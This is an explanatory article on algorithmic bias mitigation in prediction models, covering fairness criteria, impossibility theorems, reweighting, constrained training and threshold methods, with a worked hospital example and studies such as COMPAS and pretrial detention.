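# Algorithmic bias mitigation and its effect on accuracy in high-stakes AI systems

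## What does bias mitigation change in a prediction model?

Algorithmic bias is a systematic difference in how an automated system treats groups of people, such as races, sexes or age groups. It matters most when a prediction helps decide who gets extra medical care, a loan, bail or a visit from a welfare inspector. Bias mitigation is any change that developers make to a model's data, training or decision rule to reduce such differences. These changes can reduce predictive performance, and researchers disagree about how much, for whom and by which measure.

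### From records to a decision

A prediction model is trained on records of past cases. Each record holds features, such as a patient's age, blood pressure and earlier diagnoses, and a label, which is the recorded outcome the model is to predict. A training algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the model until its average error on those records is as small as possible, a method called empirical risk minimisation. A model trained this way with no condition about groups is the unconstrained baseline, and corrected models are usually compared with it.

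Logistic regression, a standard method in medical risk prediction, is a simple example of how a model computes a score. It multiplies each feature by a coefficient, adds up the results and treats the sum as the log-odds of the outcome, ln(p / (1 − p)), where the score p is the predicted probability. A neural network replaces the sum with a far more complicated function, but it can also produce a score between 0 and 1.

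To turn a score into a decision, someone has to pick a threshold and flag the people who score above it. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) argues that the choice should be based on medical consequences. In its example of surgery for ovarian tumours, a threshold of 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one that removes a cancer.

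The label a model is trained to predict can be misleading before any bias mitigation begins. *What is Fair?* (Gao, Chou and colleagues, 2024) describes a commercial tool that used healthcare cost as a stand-in for healthcare need. Health services had spent less on Black patients than on similarly ill white patients, so the tool picked too few Black patients for extra care. A model can fit such labels closely and still be wrong about who is ill.

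### A worked example

In a hypothetical hospital where the label records illness correctly, a model scores two groups of 1,000 patients, and everyone above 0.5 is flagged for a follow-up test. In group A, 500 patients score 0.6, of whom 300 are sick, and 500 score 0.1, of whom 50 are sick. In group B, 200 patients score 0.6, of whom 120 are sick, and 800 score 0.1, of whom 80 are sick. The base rate, the share of a group that has the illness, is 35% in A and 20% in B.

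In the formulas, S is the score, G is the group, Y = 1 means the patient is sick, and D = 1 means the patient is flagged. The vertical bar means "among".

A score is calibrated within groups if, among the people in each group who receive a score s, the fraction who have the predicted outcome is s, or P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = g) = s. The hospital's score meets this condition. Among patients who score 0.6, 300 of 500 in group A and 120 of 200 in group B are sick, which is 60% in each group. Among patients who score 0.1, 50 of 500 in A and 80 of 800 in B are sick, which is 10% in each.

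The true positive rate, or sensitivity, is the share of sick patients whom the model flags, P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = g). It is 300 of 350 in A (85.7%) and 120 of 200 in B (60%). Equal opportunity requires this rate to be the same in all groups. The example violates this condition, since four in ten sick patients in B don't get the test, compared with one in seven in A.

The false positive rate is the share of healthy patients in a group whom the model flags, P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = g). It is higher in group A (200 of 650, or 30.8%) than in group B (80 of 800, or 10%). Equalised odds requires both this rate and the true positive rate to match across groups.

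Demographic parity depends only on the flags and requires P(D = 1 | G = g) to be equal across groups. The hospital violates it by flagging 50% of A and 20% of B. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, object to this criterion on two grounds. A model can meet it by flagging the right people in one group and the wrong people in the other, as long as it flags the same share of each. The criterion also rules out a perfect predictor when base rates differ. In the hospital example, a perfect model would flag 35% of A and 20% of B. According to Gao and colleagues, health researchers seldom use demographic parity because many illnesses are more common in some groups than in others.

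The simplest measure of performance is overall accuracy, the share of correct decisions, P(D = Y). AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen sick patient scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between prediction and outcome, (S − Y)², and lower is better.

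| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sick | 350 (35%) | 200 (20%) | 550 (27.5%) |
| Flagged | 500 (50%) | 200 (20%) | 700 (35%) |
| True positive rate | 85.7% | 60% | 76.4% |
| False positive rate | 30.8% | 10% | 19.3% |
| Overall accuracy | 75% | 84% | 79.5% |
| AUROC | 0.775 | 0.750 | 0.785 |
| Brier score | 0.165 | 0.120 | 0.1425 |

The model is more accurate for group B but also misses a larger share of its sick patients. Accuracy is higher because most of B's members are healthy and score low, and each of them counts as a correct decision. Sensitivity differs because a larger share of A's sick patients have the higher score, even though the score is correct for both groups. When base rates differ, no model can be calibrated within groups and also satisfy equalised odds, except in special cases.

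### Changing the data

Deleting the column that records group membership, such as sex, often does little to reduce bias, because other features carry the same information. *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (Kamiran and Calders, 2011) describes a model that predicted high incomes from US census data. It favoured men by 16.5 percentage points with sex among its features and by 16.7 points without it. In Dutch census data, the same deletion cut the gap from 34.9 points to 17.9, so the effect depends on how much information about sex remains in the other features.

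Developers can deliberately mitigate bias before, during or after training. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) summarizes the usual view that changing the data beforehand works with any kind of model but gives weak guarantees about lost accuracy, changing the training tends to give the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness, and adjusting the output afterwards avoids retraining. Among the GitHub projects examined in *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (2025), 37.9% altered the data and 17.2% adjusted the output, while intervention during training had become the most popular approach over time.

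Reweighting belongs to the first family. Kamiran and Calders leave every label as it is and instead make some records count for more than others. The weight of a record from group g with outcome y is

P(G = g) × P(Y = y) / P(G = g, Y = y).

Each record's weight is the share of records with the same group and outcome that the data would contain if group and outcome were unrelated, divided by the share it actually contains. In an example with ten job applicants, employers accepted four of the five men and two of the five women. An accepted woman therefore gets a weight of 1.5, a rejected man 2, an accepted man 0.75 and a rejected woman 0.67. In the weighted data, men and women have the same acceptance rate.

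For the hospital, the formula gives sick patients in A a weight of 0.79 and healthy ones 1.12. In B the weights are 1.38 for the sick and 0.91 for the healthy. Training then runs as before. If group is among the model's features, A's 0.6 falls to 0.51 and B's rises to 0.69, while the low scores become 0.07 in A and 0.14 in B. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, give the general rule for a logistic regression that includes group. Reweighting moves each group's log-odds by

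logit P(Y = 1) − logit P(Y = 1 | G = g),

where logit p is short for ln(p / (1 − p)). Here that is −0.35 for A and +0.42 for B. Groups with an above-average base rate move down and the others move up. Since a large group dominates the average, a small group usually lies further from it and moves more.

Whether reweighting improves a model's predictions or makes them worse depends on how accurate the labels are. Ionescu and colleagues use postpartum depression as an example. If a minority group has more cases and doctors record them accurately, reweighting lowers the group's predicted risk, and more women go without help. If doctors miss cases because they screen the group less, the data understate its risk, and reweighting raises the predicted risk closer to the true level.

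Reweighting requires knowing the group of every person in the training data, but not the group of a new patient unless the model uses group as a feature. Without that feature, the hospital's reweighted model would predict 0.58 and 0.11 for patients of both groups, which is hardly a change.

### Changing the training

The reweighting formula fixes the weights, so developers can't adjust them and have to accept whatever gap between groups remains. Methods in the second family write the fairness constraint into the training problem. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) defines the task as finding the lowest error among all models whose group differences stay within a chosen tolerance. The "reductions" in the title refer to the solution method, which turns this hard problem into a series of ordinary training runs with altered penalties for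 errors.

Suppose the hospital wants demographic parity. The first training run assigns a penalty of 1 to each missed case and each false alarm, and it returns the baseline model, which flags 50% of A and 20% of B. Because this violates the constraint, the algorithm adds a penalty for flagging anyone in A, subtracts the same amount for flagging anyone in B (the amounts are equal because the groups are the same size), and trains again. Among A's high scorers, flagging is wrong 40% of the time and not flagging is wrong 60% of the time, so flagging has the lower expected penalty until the added penalty reaches 0.2. Above 0.2, training returns a model that flags nobody in A. The constraint then fails in the other direction, so the algorithm lowers the added penalty.

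The runs settle around 0.2, and the final system randomly picks one of the models they produced for each new patient. In the example, it has to flag A's high scorers 40% of the time, so that it flags 200 of A's 1,000 patients, the same 20% as in B. Overall accuracy falls from 79.5% to 76.5%, because the hospital misses 180 more sick patients in A but spares only 120 healthy ones a needless test.

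Because the decisions are partly random, two patients with identical records can get different ones. Agarwal and colleagues offer a way to search for a single fixed model instead, which loses some accuracy or modestly violates the fairness constraint. Their method covers demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalised odds. It cannot cover calibration, because a calibration condition groups people by the model's own output, and the method requires groups that stay fixed while the model changes.

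As with reweighting, developers need to know group membership only for the training data. The features must still contain some information about group membership, or no model could treat high scorers in group A differently from those in group B.

### Changing the threshold

Hardt, Price and Srebro change the rule that turns a trained model's score into a decision, without changing the model itself. To build the new rule, they need the score, group and outcome for each case in a set of past cases. They do not need the features or access to the training process, so a hospital could apply the method to a model it had bought. However, the hospital would need to know each new patient's group when making a decision.

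Each possible threshold gives a group a false positive rate and a true positive rate. Plotting these pairs for all thresholds produces the group's receiver operating characteristic curve. Equal opportunity means choosing a point with the same true positive rate on every group's curve. When scores vary finely, one fixed threshold per group is enough to do this.

The hospital's score has only two values, so fixed thresholds can give group A a true positive rate of 0, 85.7% or 100% and group B a rate of 0, 60% or 100%. The groups can match only at 0 or 100%, where the hospital flags nobody or everybody. Randomised thresholds make the rates in between possible. The hospital sets an upper and a lower threshold for a group, flags everyone above the upper one and nobody below the lower one, and randomly selects which of the remaining patients to flag. Equalised odds usually requires randomisation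 even with a fine-grained score, because the true and false positive rates must both match and the groups' ROC curves may not cross at a useful point. The extra errors can be missed cases or false alarms, depending on which group's rates change.

Hardt and colleagues compared the criteria on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with race as the group and failure to repay a debt as the outcome. They assumed a lender who breaks even when 82% of borrowers repay, and measured each rule's profit against the maximum possible. A single threshold for everybody kept 99.3% of the maximum profit, equal opportunity 92.8%, equalised odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%. Every rule used the same score, so the differences come entirely from the criterion. Equalised odds was expensive because the score predicted best for white borrowers, and the criterion required the lender to classify everyone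 "as poorly as the hardest group".

### Accurate by which measure?

Profit is one way to measure what is lost when a model is corrected for bias. Papers on bias mitigation more often report accuracy or AUROC, but either can stay the same while something important gets worse.

In the hospital example, reweighting gives A's high scorers a score of 0.51 and B's a score of 0.69. Both are still above the 0.5 threshold, so the hospital flags exactly the same people. Accuracy stays at 79.5%, and AUROC stays at 0.775 in A, 0.750 in B and 0.785 for both groups together. But the scores no longer match the patients' actual risk, since 60% of the patients at 0.51 are sick and so are 60% of those at 0.69. Of these metrics, only the Brier score gets worse, rising slightly from 0.1425 to 0.146. If the hospital raised its threshold to 0.55, it would still flag the same people under the original scores. Under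 the reweighted scores, all 500 high scorers in A would fall below the threshold, and the group's true positive rate would drop from 85.7% to zero, with all three AUROC figures unchanged.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every predicted risk by 100 would leave AUROC unchanged, even though no woman with a tumour would then qualify for advanced surgery.

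Rebalancing training data also made predictions less accurate for real patients. *Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) took ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients and rebalanced the training data so that sick and healthy cases were equally common. This was meant to help models predict rare outcomes rather than to treat groups alike, but the technique is closely related to reweighting. AUROC fell by between 0.002 and 0.01, depending on the rebalancing method. Brier scores rose by 0.029 to 0.080, a large increase given that the hospital's baseline model scores 0.1425, and the predicted risks no longer matched how often patients fell ill. The paper also notes that developers can often get the same extra sensitivity by lowering the threshold on a well-calibrated model.

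Another weakness of overall accuracy is that it counts a missed case and a false alarm equally. The clinicians whom Van Calster and colleagues consulted put reasonable risk thresholds for ovarian surgery between 5% and 40%. At 5%, one missed cancer weighs as much as 19 unnecessary operations. With that weighting, the baseline rule for the 2,000 patients, which misses 130 sick people and raises 280 false alarms, has a total harm of 130 × 19 + 280 = 2,750. Flagging everyone misses nobody and raises 1,450 false alarms, for a total of 1,450. Flagging everyone therefore does about half as much harm as the baseline rule, even though its accuracy is only 27.5%. So low accuracy alone doesn't show that a model is over-cautious, meaning that it flags more often than the harms of its errors justify.

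Overall accuracy also doesn't show which group bears the errors. Ionescu and colleagues simulated 3,000 datasets in which the labels were correct and a minority group, a fifth of the population, had a higher base rate than the majority (13.5% against 10%). Reweighting changed overall accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points for all six types of model they tried. With logistic regression, the gap between the groups in the percentage of cases missed shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1. About three-quarters of that reduction came from missing more of the minority's cases. The percentage missed in that group rose from 30.7% to 36.8%, or roughly 82 more missed cases for every 10,000 of its members.

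## Must a fairer model be less accurate?

People who say that fairness and accuracy conflict may mean either that fairness criteria conflict with one another, so a model that meets one has to violate another, or that a model loses accuracy when developers make it meet a criterion. Researchers have proved versions of both claims, under different conditions and with different exceptions.

### Unequal base rates, unequal errors

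The conflict between criteria became a public dispute in 2016 over COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Its developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally likely to be right for both groups. Both findings were correct, and *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that they are connected.

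The argument uses the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people who have the outcome. Suppose a group has N members and a base rate of p. Then Np people have the outcome, and the model flags Np × TPR of them, where TPR is the true positive rate. It also flags N(1 − p) × FPR people who don't have the outcome, where FPR is the false positive rate. Among flagged people, the ratio of those without the outcome to those with it is (1 − PPV)/PPV, so

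N(1 − p) × FPR = Np × TPR × (1 − PPV)/PPV.

Dividing both sides by N(1 − p) gives

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR.

In the hospital example, 60% of flagged patients in each group are sick. The formula gives 0.538 × 0.667 × 0.857 = 0.308 for group A and 0.25 × 0.667 × 0.6 = 0.1 for group B, matching the false positive rates in the table. If the hospital lowered A's true positive rate to B's 60% and kept PPV at 60%, A's false positive rate would still be 21.5%, more than twice B's. When base rates differ, PPV and both error rates can be equal across groups only if the rule produces no false positives or no true positives.

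In Chouldechova's data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. The odds of reoffending were therefore 1.04 for Black defendants and 0.64 for white defendants. When positive predictive value (PPV) is equal for both groups, the ratio of false positive rate to true positive rate is thus about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. Equalising the false positive rates as well would have meant missing about 70% of the Black defendants who went on to reoffend. Chouldechova suggests that it may sometimes be better to let PPV differ, and finds that even a small difference allows a wide range of error rates.

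### The impossibility theorem

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result about scores, before anyone picks a threshold. They set three conditions, which are that scores are calibrated within each group, that sick people have the same average score in every group, and that healthy people have the same average score in every group. The two conditions on average scores are a looser version of equalised odds. No score can meet all three unless the groups have the same base rate or the features predict the outcome perfectly.

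The proof is short. Let x be the average score of healthy people and y the average score of sick people, and suppose both are the same in each group. In a calibrated group the scores add up to the number of sick people, so the average score equals the base rate:

(1 − p)x + py = p.

Each base rate gives a straight line in x and y, and the lines for two different base rates cross only at x = 0, y = 1. At that point every healthy person scores 0 and every sick person scores 1, so prediction is perfect.

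The hospital's score is calibrated, so it cannot also meet both conditions on average scores. Sick patients average 0.529 in A and 0.4 in B, and healthy patients average 0.254 in A and 0.15 in B. The theorem applies to scores from any source, including human judgement. When base rates are equal, it guarantees only that some score meets all three conditions, and that score may be one that gives everybody the same number.

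Replacing one of these criteria with demographic parity does not remove the conflict. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) derives the conflicts between each pair of criteria from a common starting point. When base rates differ, a score that meets demographic parity and equalised odds at every threshold carries no information about the outcome. Equalised odds at every threshold and calibration together require perfect prediction, and no score can combine demographic parity at every threshold with calibration. The paper also proves that no finite checklist of group comparisons can certify a model as fair, because if the groups' data differ in any way, some further comparison will reveal a gap. This standard is very demanding because it treats every difference in the data as potential unfairness.

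These theorems rule out meeting the criteria exactly at the same time, but a developer may accept meeting them approximately. If a rule has the same true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) in both groups, the gap between the shares it flags is the base-rate gap multiplied by (TPR − FPR). With the hospital's 15-point gap in base rates, a rule whose TPR exceeds its FPR by 40 points would miss demographic parity by only 6 points. Bell, Bynum and Drushchak (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, show that slightly relaxing the criteria allows a large set of models to satisfy several of them together. This is consistent with the proof by Kleinberg and colleagues that no such models remain as the tolerance shrinks to zero. How serious the conflict is depends on the base-rate gap and on how large a violation people will accept.

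### The cost of a constraint

A developer who gives up calibration in order to get equalised odds has settled the conflict between criteria, but may still lose accuracy. The reason is a simple fact about minimisation. Let H be all the models the developer could train, such as every logistic regression on a given set of features, and let F be those members of H that meet the fairness constraint. Every model in F is also in H, so

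lowest error in F ≥ lowest error in H.

*Classification with Fairness Constraints* (2018) defines the price of a fairness constraint as the lowest error among models that meet it minus the lowest error among all models. This difference is zero if at least one of the most accurate models meets the constraint. Otherwise, the constraint is binding and the difference is positive.

The loss in accuracy depends on which patients' decisions change. If a patient's true risk is s, reversing the more accurate decision adds |2s − 1| expected errors. That is 0.8 for a patient at 0.1, 0.2 for a patient at 0.6, and almost nothing for a patient near 0.5. Demographic parity lowered the hospital's accuracy by 3 percentage points because it left 300 of A's high scorers unflagged, adding 0.2 expected errors for each.

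Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, proved that the loss of accuracy depends on how closely a person's probability of having the outcome tracks their probability of belonging to a particular group. If the two are unrelated, a single threshold already flags the same share of each group, so demographic parity doesn't reduce accuracy. If they are closely related, developers have to override many confident predictions to achieve parity.

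The minimisation argument holds only when the data, labels, class of models and measure of error stay the same. A constrained model can do better on new data if the baseline has fitted quirks of its training records. It can also do better on a measure that the baseline was not trained to minimise. When the labels are biased, a model that matches them less closely may predict the real outcome more accurately.

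### One threshold for everybody

*Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) applied the same reasoning to pretrial detention and estimated the loss. Detaining a defendant prevents a violent crime with probability r, the defendant's risk, and has a social cost c, measured in crimes prevented. The expected net benefit is r − c, so detention is worthwhile exactly when r is at least c. Race does not appear in this condition, so the best unconstrained rule uses one threshold for everybody. If the rule must also equalise detention rates or false positive rates, the best version generally has a different threshold for each race.

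"Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness" estimates how fairness constraints affect violent crime, using records of 3,377 Black and white defendants from Broward County. Its risk model, trained without race, predicted arrest for a violent crime within two years with an AUROC of 0.75, against 0.73 for COMPAS. The study then compared rules that each detained 30% of defendants. For each fairness constraint, the table shows how many detainees the single-threshold rule would have released, and the estimated increase in violent crime by released defendants relative to that rule.

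| Fairness constraint | Detainees the single threshold would release | Increase in violent crime |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates (demographic parity) | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among defendants with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

The single threshold had a drawback too, since it detained 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among defendants not later arrested for a violent crime, the rates were 32% and 14%.

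Equal base rates would not generally remove this trade-off, although they are an exception to the impossibility theorem. Two groups can have the same average risk while one has more people at the high end. More of that group will then be above any high threshold, and its false positive rate will usually be higher.

A single threshold also doesn't guarantee equal treatment, because the outcome depends on how informative the scores are for each group. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine that 20% of white defendants and 20% of Black defendants reoffend. An official who wants to release all white defendants gives each of them a score of 20%, but uses prior arrests to split Black defendants into scores of 10%, 20% and 40%. Both sets of scores are calibrated, but with a threshold of 30%, the official detains some Black defendants and no white ones.

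The percentages in the table come from one county and assume that 30% of defendants are jailed under every rule. The paper points to ways of changing that assumption, such as detaining fewer people of every race or replacing jail with supervision, which would make each wrong decision less harmful.

### The accounting identity

The results so far treat each criterion as something a model either meets or fails. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, measure how far a score departs from the criteria and link the total to accuracy. They assume that the score is globally calibrated, meaning that among all people with a score of s, both groups together, a share s have the outcome. For a yes-or-no outcome, they prove that

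weighted miscalibration + weighted error imbalance = mean squared error × [P(A | sick) − P(A | healthy)].

Among patients with a given score, miscalibration is the share of A's patients who are sick minus the share of B's patients who are sick. Error imbalance is the difference between the groups' average scores, calculated separately for sick and healthy patients. The weight on each difference is the share of all patients it covers, multiplied by q(1 − q), where q is the fraction of the covered patients who belong to A. The q(1 − q) factor gives more weight to differences that cover patients split more evenly between A and B.

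In the hospital, the mean squared error is the Brier score, 0.1425. Group A makes up 63.6% of sick patients (350 of 550) and 44.8% of healthy ones (650 of 1,450), a difference of 0.1881. The right-hand side is therefore 0.1425 × 0.1881 = 0.0268. On the left-hand side, miscalibration is zero because the score is calibrated in each group. Among sick patients, the gap in average scores is 0.129 with a weight of 0.0636, which contributes 0.0082. Among healthy patients, the gap is 0.104 with a weight of 0.1793, which contributes 0.0186. Error imbalance is the sum of these two contributions and accounts for the full 0.0268.

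The identity comes from splitting up the covariance between illness and group, which measures how strongly they go together. This covariance equals V(Y) × D, where V(Y) is the variance of the outcome and D is the difference in A's share between sick and healthy patients. Subtracting the weighted miscalibration leaves the covariance between score and group. Illness accounts for V(S) × D of that, where V(S) is the variance of the score, and the rest is error imbalance. Weighted miscalibration and error imbalance therefore add up to [V(Y) − V(S)] × D. For a globally calibrated score, V(Y) − V(S) is the mean squared error, which in the hospital is 0.1994 − 0.0569 = 0.1425.

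Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the total unfairness budget. They describe accuracy and fairness as complements because base rates and group sizes fix D, so developers can shrink the budget only by making the score more accurate. Suppose the hospital tried to remove error imbalance by giving all 2,000 patients a score of 0.275, the overall base rate. Sick patients would then have the same average score in both groups, as would healthy ones. But the mean squared error would rise to 0.1994 and total unfairness to 0.0375. All of that unfairness would be miscalibration, because 0.275 is too low for A and too high for B.

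The total is a signed sum, however, so gaps in opposite directions cancel. Suppose two groups are the same size and half of each group is sick. A score predicts group A perfectly and gives everyone in group B 0.5. Sick people in A score 0.5 higher than sick people in B, and healthy people in A score 0.5 lower than healthy people in B. The weighted sum is zero even though the score is useless for B. The total would also be zero if everyone in A scored 0.5, so making the score much more accurate for A creates large gaps without changing the total. Elzayn and Goldin acknowledge that such offsets may not be ethically acceptable. Their claim that accuracy and fairness are complements holds for the net total, but a particular gap can still widen as a model improves.

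They tested the identity on four public datasets, grouping people by race in COMPAS, by sex in US census income data, and by age in German credit records and a Portuguese bank's marketing data. They left the group out of the features and recalibrated each model. As they added features to four kinds of model, the mean squared error fell and the total shrank closely in line with the formula. The identity is true by algebra, so this match mainly shows that sampling error is small.

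Algebra alone can't settle whether a given method will reduce accuracy, so their comparison of mitigation methods is more informative. They tried nine methods from two software libraries, including reweighting and constrained training. Methods that reduced either miscalibration or error imbalance tended to increase the other and to lower accuracy, which made the total larger. The same happened with a logistic regression as they raised its penalty on error imbalance. When the penalty covered only people who had the outcome, the gap among everyone else shrank in some datasets, but in COMPAS it grew in the opposite direction.

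The link to accuracy is weaker when the outcome has more than two values. Suppose severity of illness is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a test shows only whether a patient is in the lower or upper half, so the score is either 0.25 or 0.75. One group makes up 10% of the lower half and 90% of the upper half, and within each half severity is unrelated to group. Average severity is 0.7 in that group and 0.3 in the other. The score is far from perfect, yet it is calibrated in both groups, and patients with the same severity get the same score whatever their group. For outcomes like this, a more accurate model can have a larger total. Elzayn and Goldin prove that the impossibility returns if a group's share changes in only one direction as severity rises and average predictions vary no more than severity.

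### Errors that no rule can avoid

*No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026) measures unfairness only by the ratio between two groups' error rates, so its results do not depend on conflicts between fairness criteria. In its main inequality, e is the lowest error rate that any rule can achieve for a given group. A rule with the same error rate in that group as in the rest of the population must therefore have an overall error rate of at least e. The inequality applies to any non-negative measure of error, including measures for predictions of outcomes with many values.

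The hospital's baseline is wrong about 25% of patients in A and 16% in B, and no rule based on its scores can do better for A. The hospital can therefore equalize the error rates only by raising B's to at least 25%. It would have to make 90 extra mistakes in B without avoiding any in A, and overall accuracy would fall from 79.5% to 75%. Achieving equality by making one group worse off and helping nobody is called levelling down.

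Smola and Smola found a similar pattern with equalised odds on census income data, COMPAS and Californian income data. They measured how informative a rule was by its true positive rate minus its false positive rate. In all 30 combinations of dataset and random split, the best rule with exact equalised odds was as informative for the harder-to-predict group as the best threshold on the score, so the whole loss fell on the other group.

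Than also shows that a limited class of models can have the same effect as an unpredictable outcome. If no model in the class fits a group well, equalizing error rates again means more errors for other groups. In this case, though, a richer model or better features would help.

A further theorem, about learning from finite data, is less convincing. It shows that on tasks where a perfect rule exists, the expected ratio of error rates can be at least 1/4 for any training method. A ratio of 1 means equal error rates, so this bound does not rule them out. The proof also divides part of the population into at least twice as many regions as there are training records and assigns each region a random label. Any method would do badly on that part, with or without a fairness constraint, so this example does not establish the paper's claim that strict fairness may need exponentially more data.

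Than's trade-off and Elzayn and Goldin's complements are compatible because they concern different questions. With the available information fixed, forcing two error rates to match can only add errors. But a new test that identified more of A's sick patients would lower both the error rate that the hospital can't currently avoid in A and the Brier score.

### What the proofs assume

All these results are based on recorded outcomes, which may not match the underlying behaviour or illness. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so some defendants recorded as not reoffending probably did. If police catch one group more often, recorded base rates can differ even when behaviour doesn't. Corbett-Davies and colleagues think this matters less for violent crime, where the racial make-up of arrests is in line with victims' reports.

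The theorems also assume that risk is known. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the true share of positive cases is available for every combination of features. This makes their impossibility result stronger, because real developers know less. The assumption is more of a problem for the single-threshold rule. If a model overestimates risk in one group, applying the same threshold to everyone's scores holds that group to a stricter standard and no longer maximizes public safety.

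Finally, the proofs compare rules for a fixed population with fixed base rates, and leave out how decisions affect people afterwards. Corbett-Davies and colleagues maximise only the immediate benefit. They note that favouring minority applicants for loans might bring later benefits by making up for past underinvestment in their communities. Accuracy measured on past records would not show this gain.

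## Why can equalising error rates cause more missed cases or more false alarms?

A rule that two groups must have equal error rates doesn't specify what the shared rate should be. The hospital's model finds 85.7% of the sick patients in group A and 60% of those in group B. The hospital can meet equal opportunity by lowering the detection rate in group A or raising it in group B, and the two options harm different people.

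### Two ways to close the gap

To bring A down to 60%, the hospital randomly leaves 150 of A's 500 high scorers unflagged. It then misses 90 more sick patients in A and spares 60 healthy ones a needless test. Nobody in B benefits, and accuracy falls from 79.5% to 78.0%.

To bring B up to 85.7%, the hospital has to look for sick people among B's 800 low scorers. One in ten is sick, but the score doesn't show which, so the hospital flags about 514 of them at random. That finds about 51 more sick people and flags about 463 more healthy ones. Accuracy drops to 58.9%, below the 72.5% the hospital would get by flagging nobody.

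| Rule | Missed in A | Missed in B | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 50 | 80 | 280 | 79.5% |
| Lower A's true positive rate to 60% | 140 | 80 | 220 | 78.0% |
| Raise B's true positive rate to 85.7% | 50 | 29 | 743 | 58.9% |
| Equalised odds | 119 | 68 | 344 | 73.5% |
| Flag nobody | 350 | 200 | 0 | 72.5% |
| Flag everybody | 0 | 0 | 1,450 | 27.5% |

An algorithm that counts all errors equally will meet the constraint by levelling down, lowering A's rate, because this adds fewer errors than changing decisions in B. Reversing a decision adds 0.2 expected errors for a patient at 0.6 and 0.8 for a patient at 0.1, so the 150 reversals in A would add 30 errors and the 514 in B would add 411.

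Equalised odds causes more missed cases in A and more false alarms in B. The most accurate rule that meets it flags only 77% of A's high scorers, while in B it flags all the high scorers and 15% of the low scorers. As a result, the hospital misses 69 more sick patients in A. In B it finds 12 more, but also raises 110 more false alarms.

Few hospitals would treat a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad. If a missed case does as much harm as w false alarms, lowering A's rate adds 90w − 60 to the total harm, and raising B's rate adds 463 − 51w. The two are equal when w is about 3.7. Above that, over-flagging is the less harmful way to meet the constraint.

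Raising B's rate can still be a bad decision. Among low scorers, the hospital raises nine false alarms for every sick person it finds, so without the constraint it would flag them only if w, the harm of a missed case relative to a false alarm, were above 9. When w is between 3.7 and 9, the hospital flags them only to meet the constraint, and the model flags too many people. At w = 5, for instance, total harm is 930 under the baseline, 1,136 if the hospital raises B's rate and 1,320 if it lowers A's.

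When the score has more possible values, the least harmful way to equalise error rates usually changes decisions in both groups. In *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) estimated diabetes risk from age, body mass index and race, using survey data on 18,000 American adults. They assumed screening was worthwhile above a risk of 1.5%, which implies that one missed case is as bad as about 66 needless screenings. At that threshold, the model missed 1.7% of diabetes cases among white patients and less than 0.1% among Asian patients.

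Thresholds of 0.9% for white patients and 2.5% for Asian patients would bring both rates to 0.7%. But white patients with a risk between 0.9% and 1.5% would get screening whose drawbacks outweigh its benefits for them. Asian patients with a risk between 1.5% and 2.5% would go without screening that they could expect to benefit from.

### Levelling down by default

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that standard methods level down (make results worse for better-off groups) by default, because they select the most accurate model with a small enough gap between groups. Reversing the model's least certain decisions reduces accuracy the least, and every group has some of these decisions.

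Their example is a lung cancer model that misses more cases among Black patients than among white patients. Developers can start by changing the least certain "low risk" ratings of Black patients to "high risk", which finds more cancers but raises more false alarms. At some point, further changes would reduce accuracy too much. The developers can still shrink the gap by changing white patients' ratings from "high risk" to "low risk", but this finds no additional cancers.

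Mittelstadt and colleagues ran example code from two popular fairness toolkits, FairLearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, on income and credit data. In both, the gap between groups shrank because the better-off group's rate fell while the worse-off group's rate rose. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, since the worse-off group gained something. They concede that such results can't settle whether the losses were necessary. They blame the usual way of reporting results, which gives overall accuracy and the difference between groups, so readers can't tell which group lost.

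In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) found that existing mitigation methods lowered accuracy even for the worst-performing group. They trained neural networks to recognise attributes such as eyeglasses in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and grouped the photographs by sex. The methods included oversampling, adversarial training and penalties on the gap between groups. Averaged over 13 attributes, all of them were less accurate for the worst-performing group than a baseline trained without fairness constraints. Researchers have since reported this effect, called levelling down, in chest X-ray models too.

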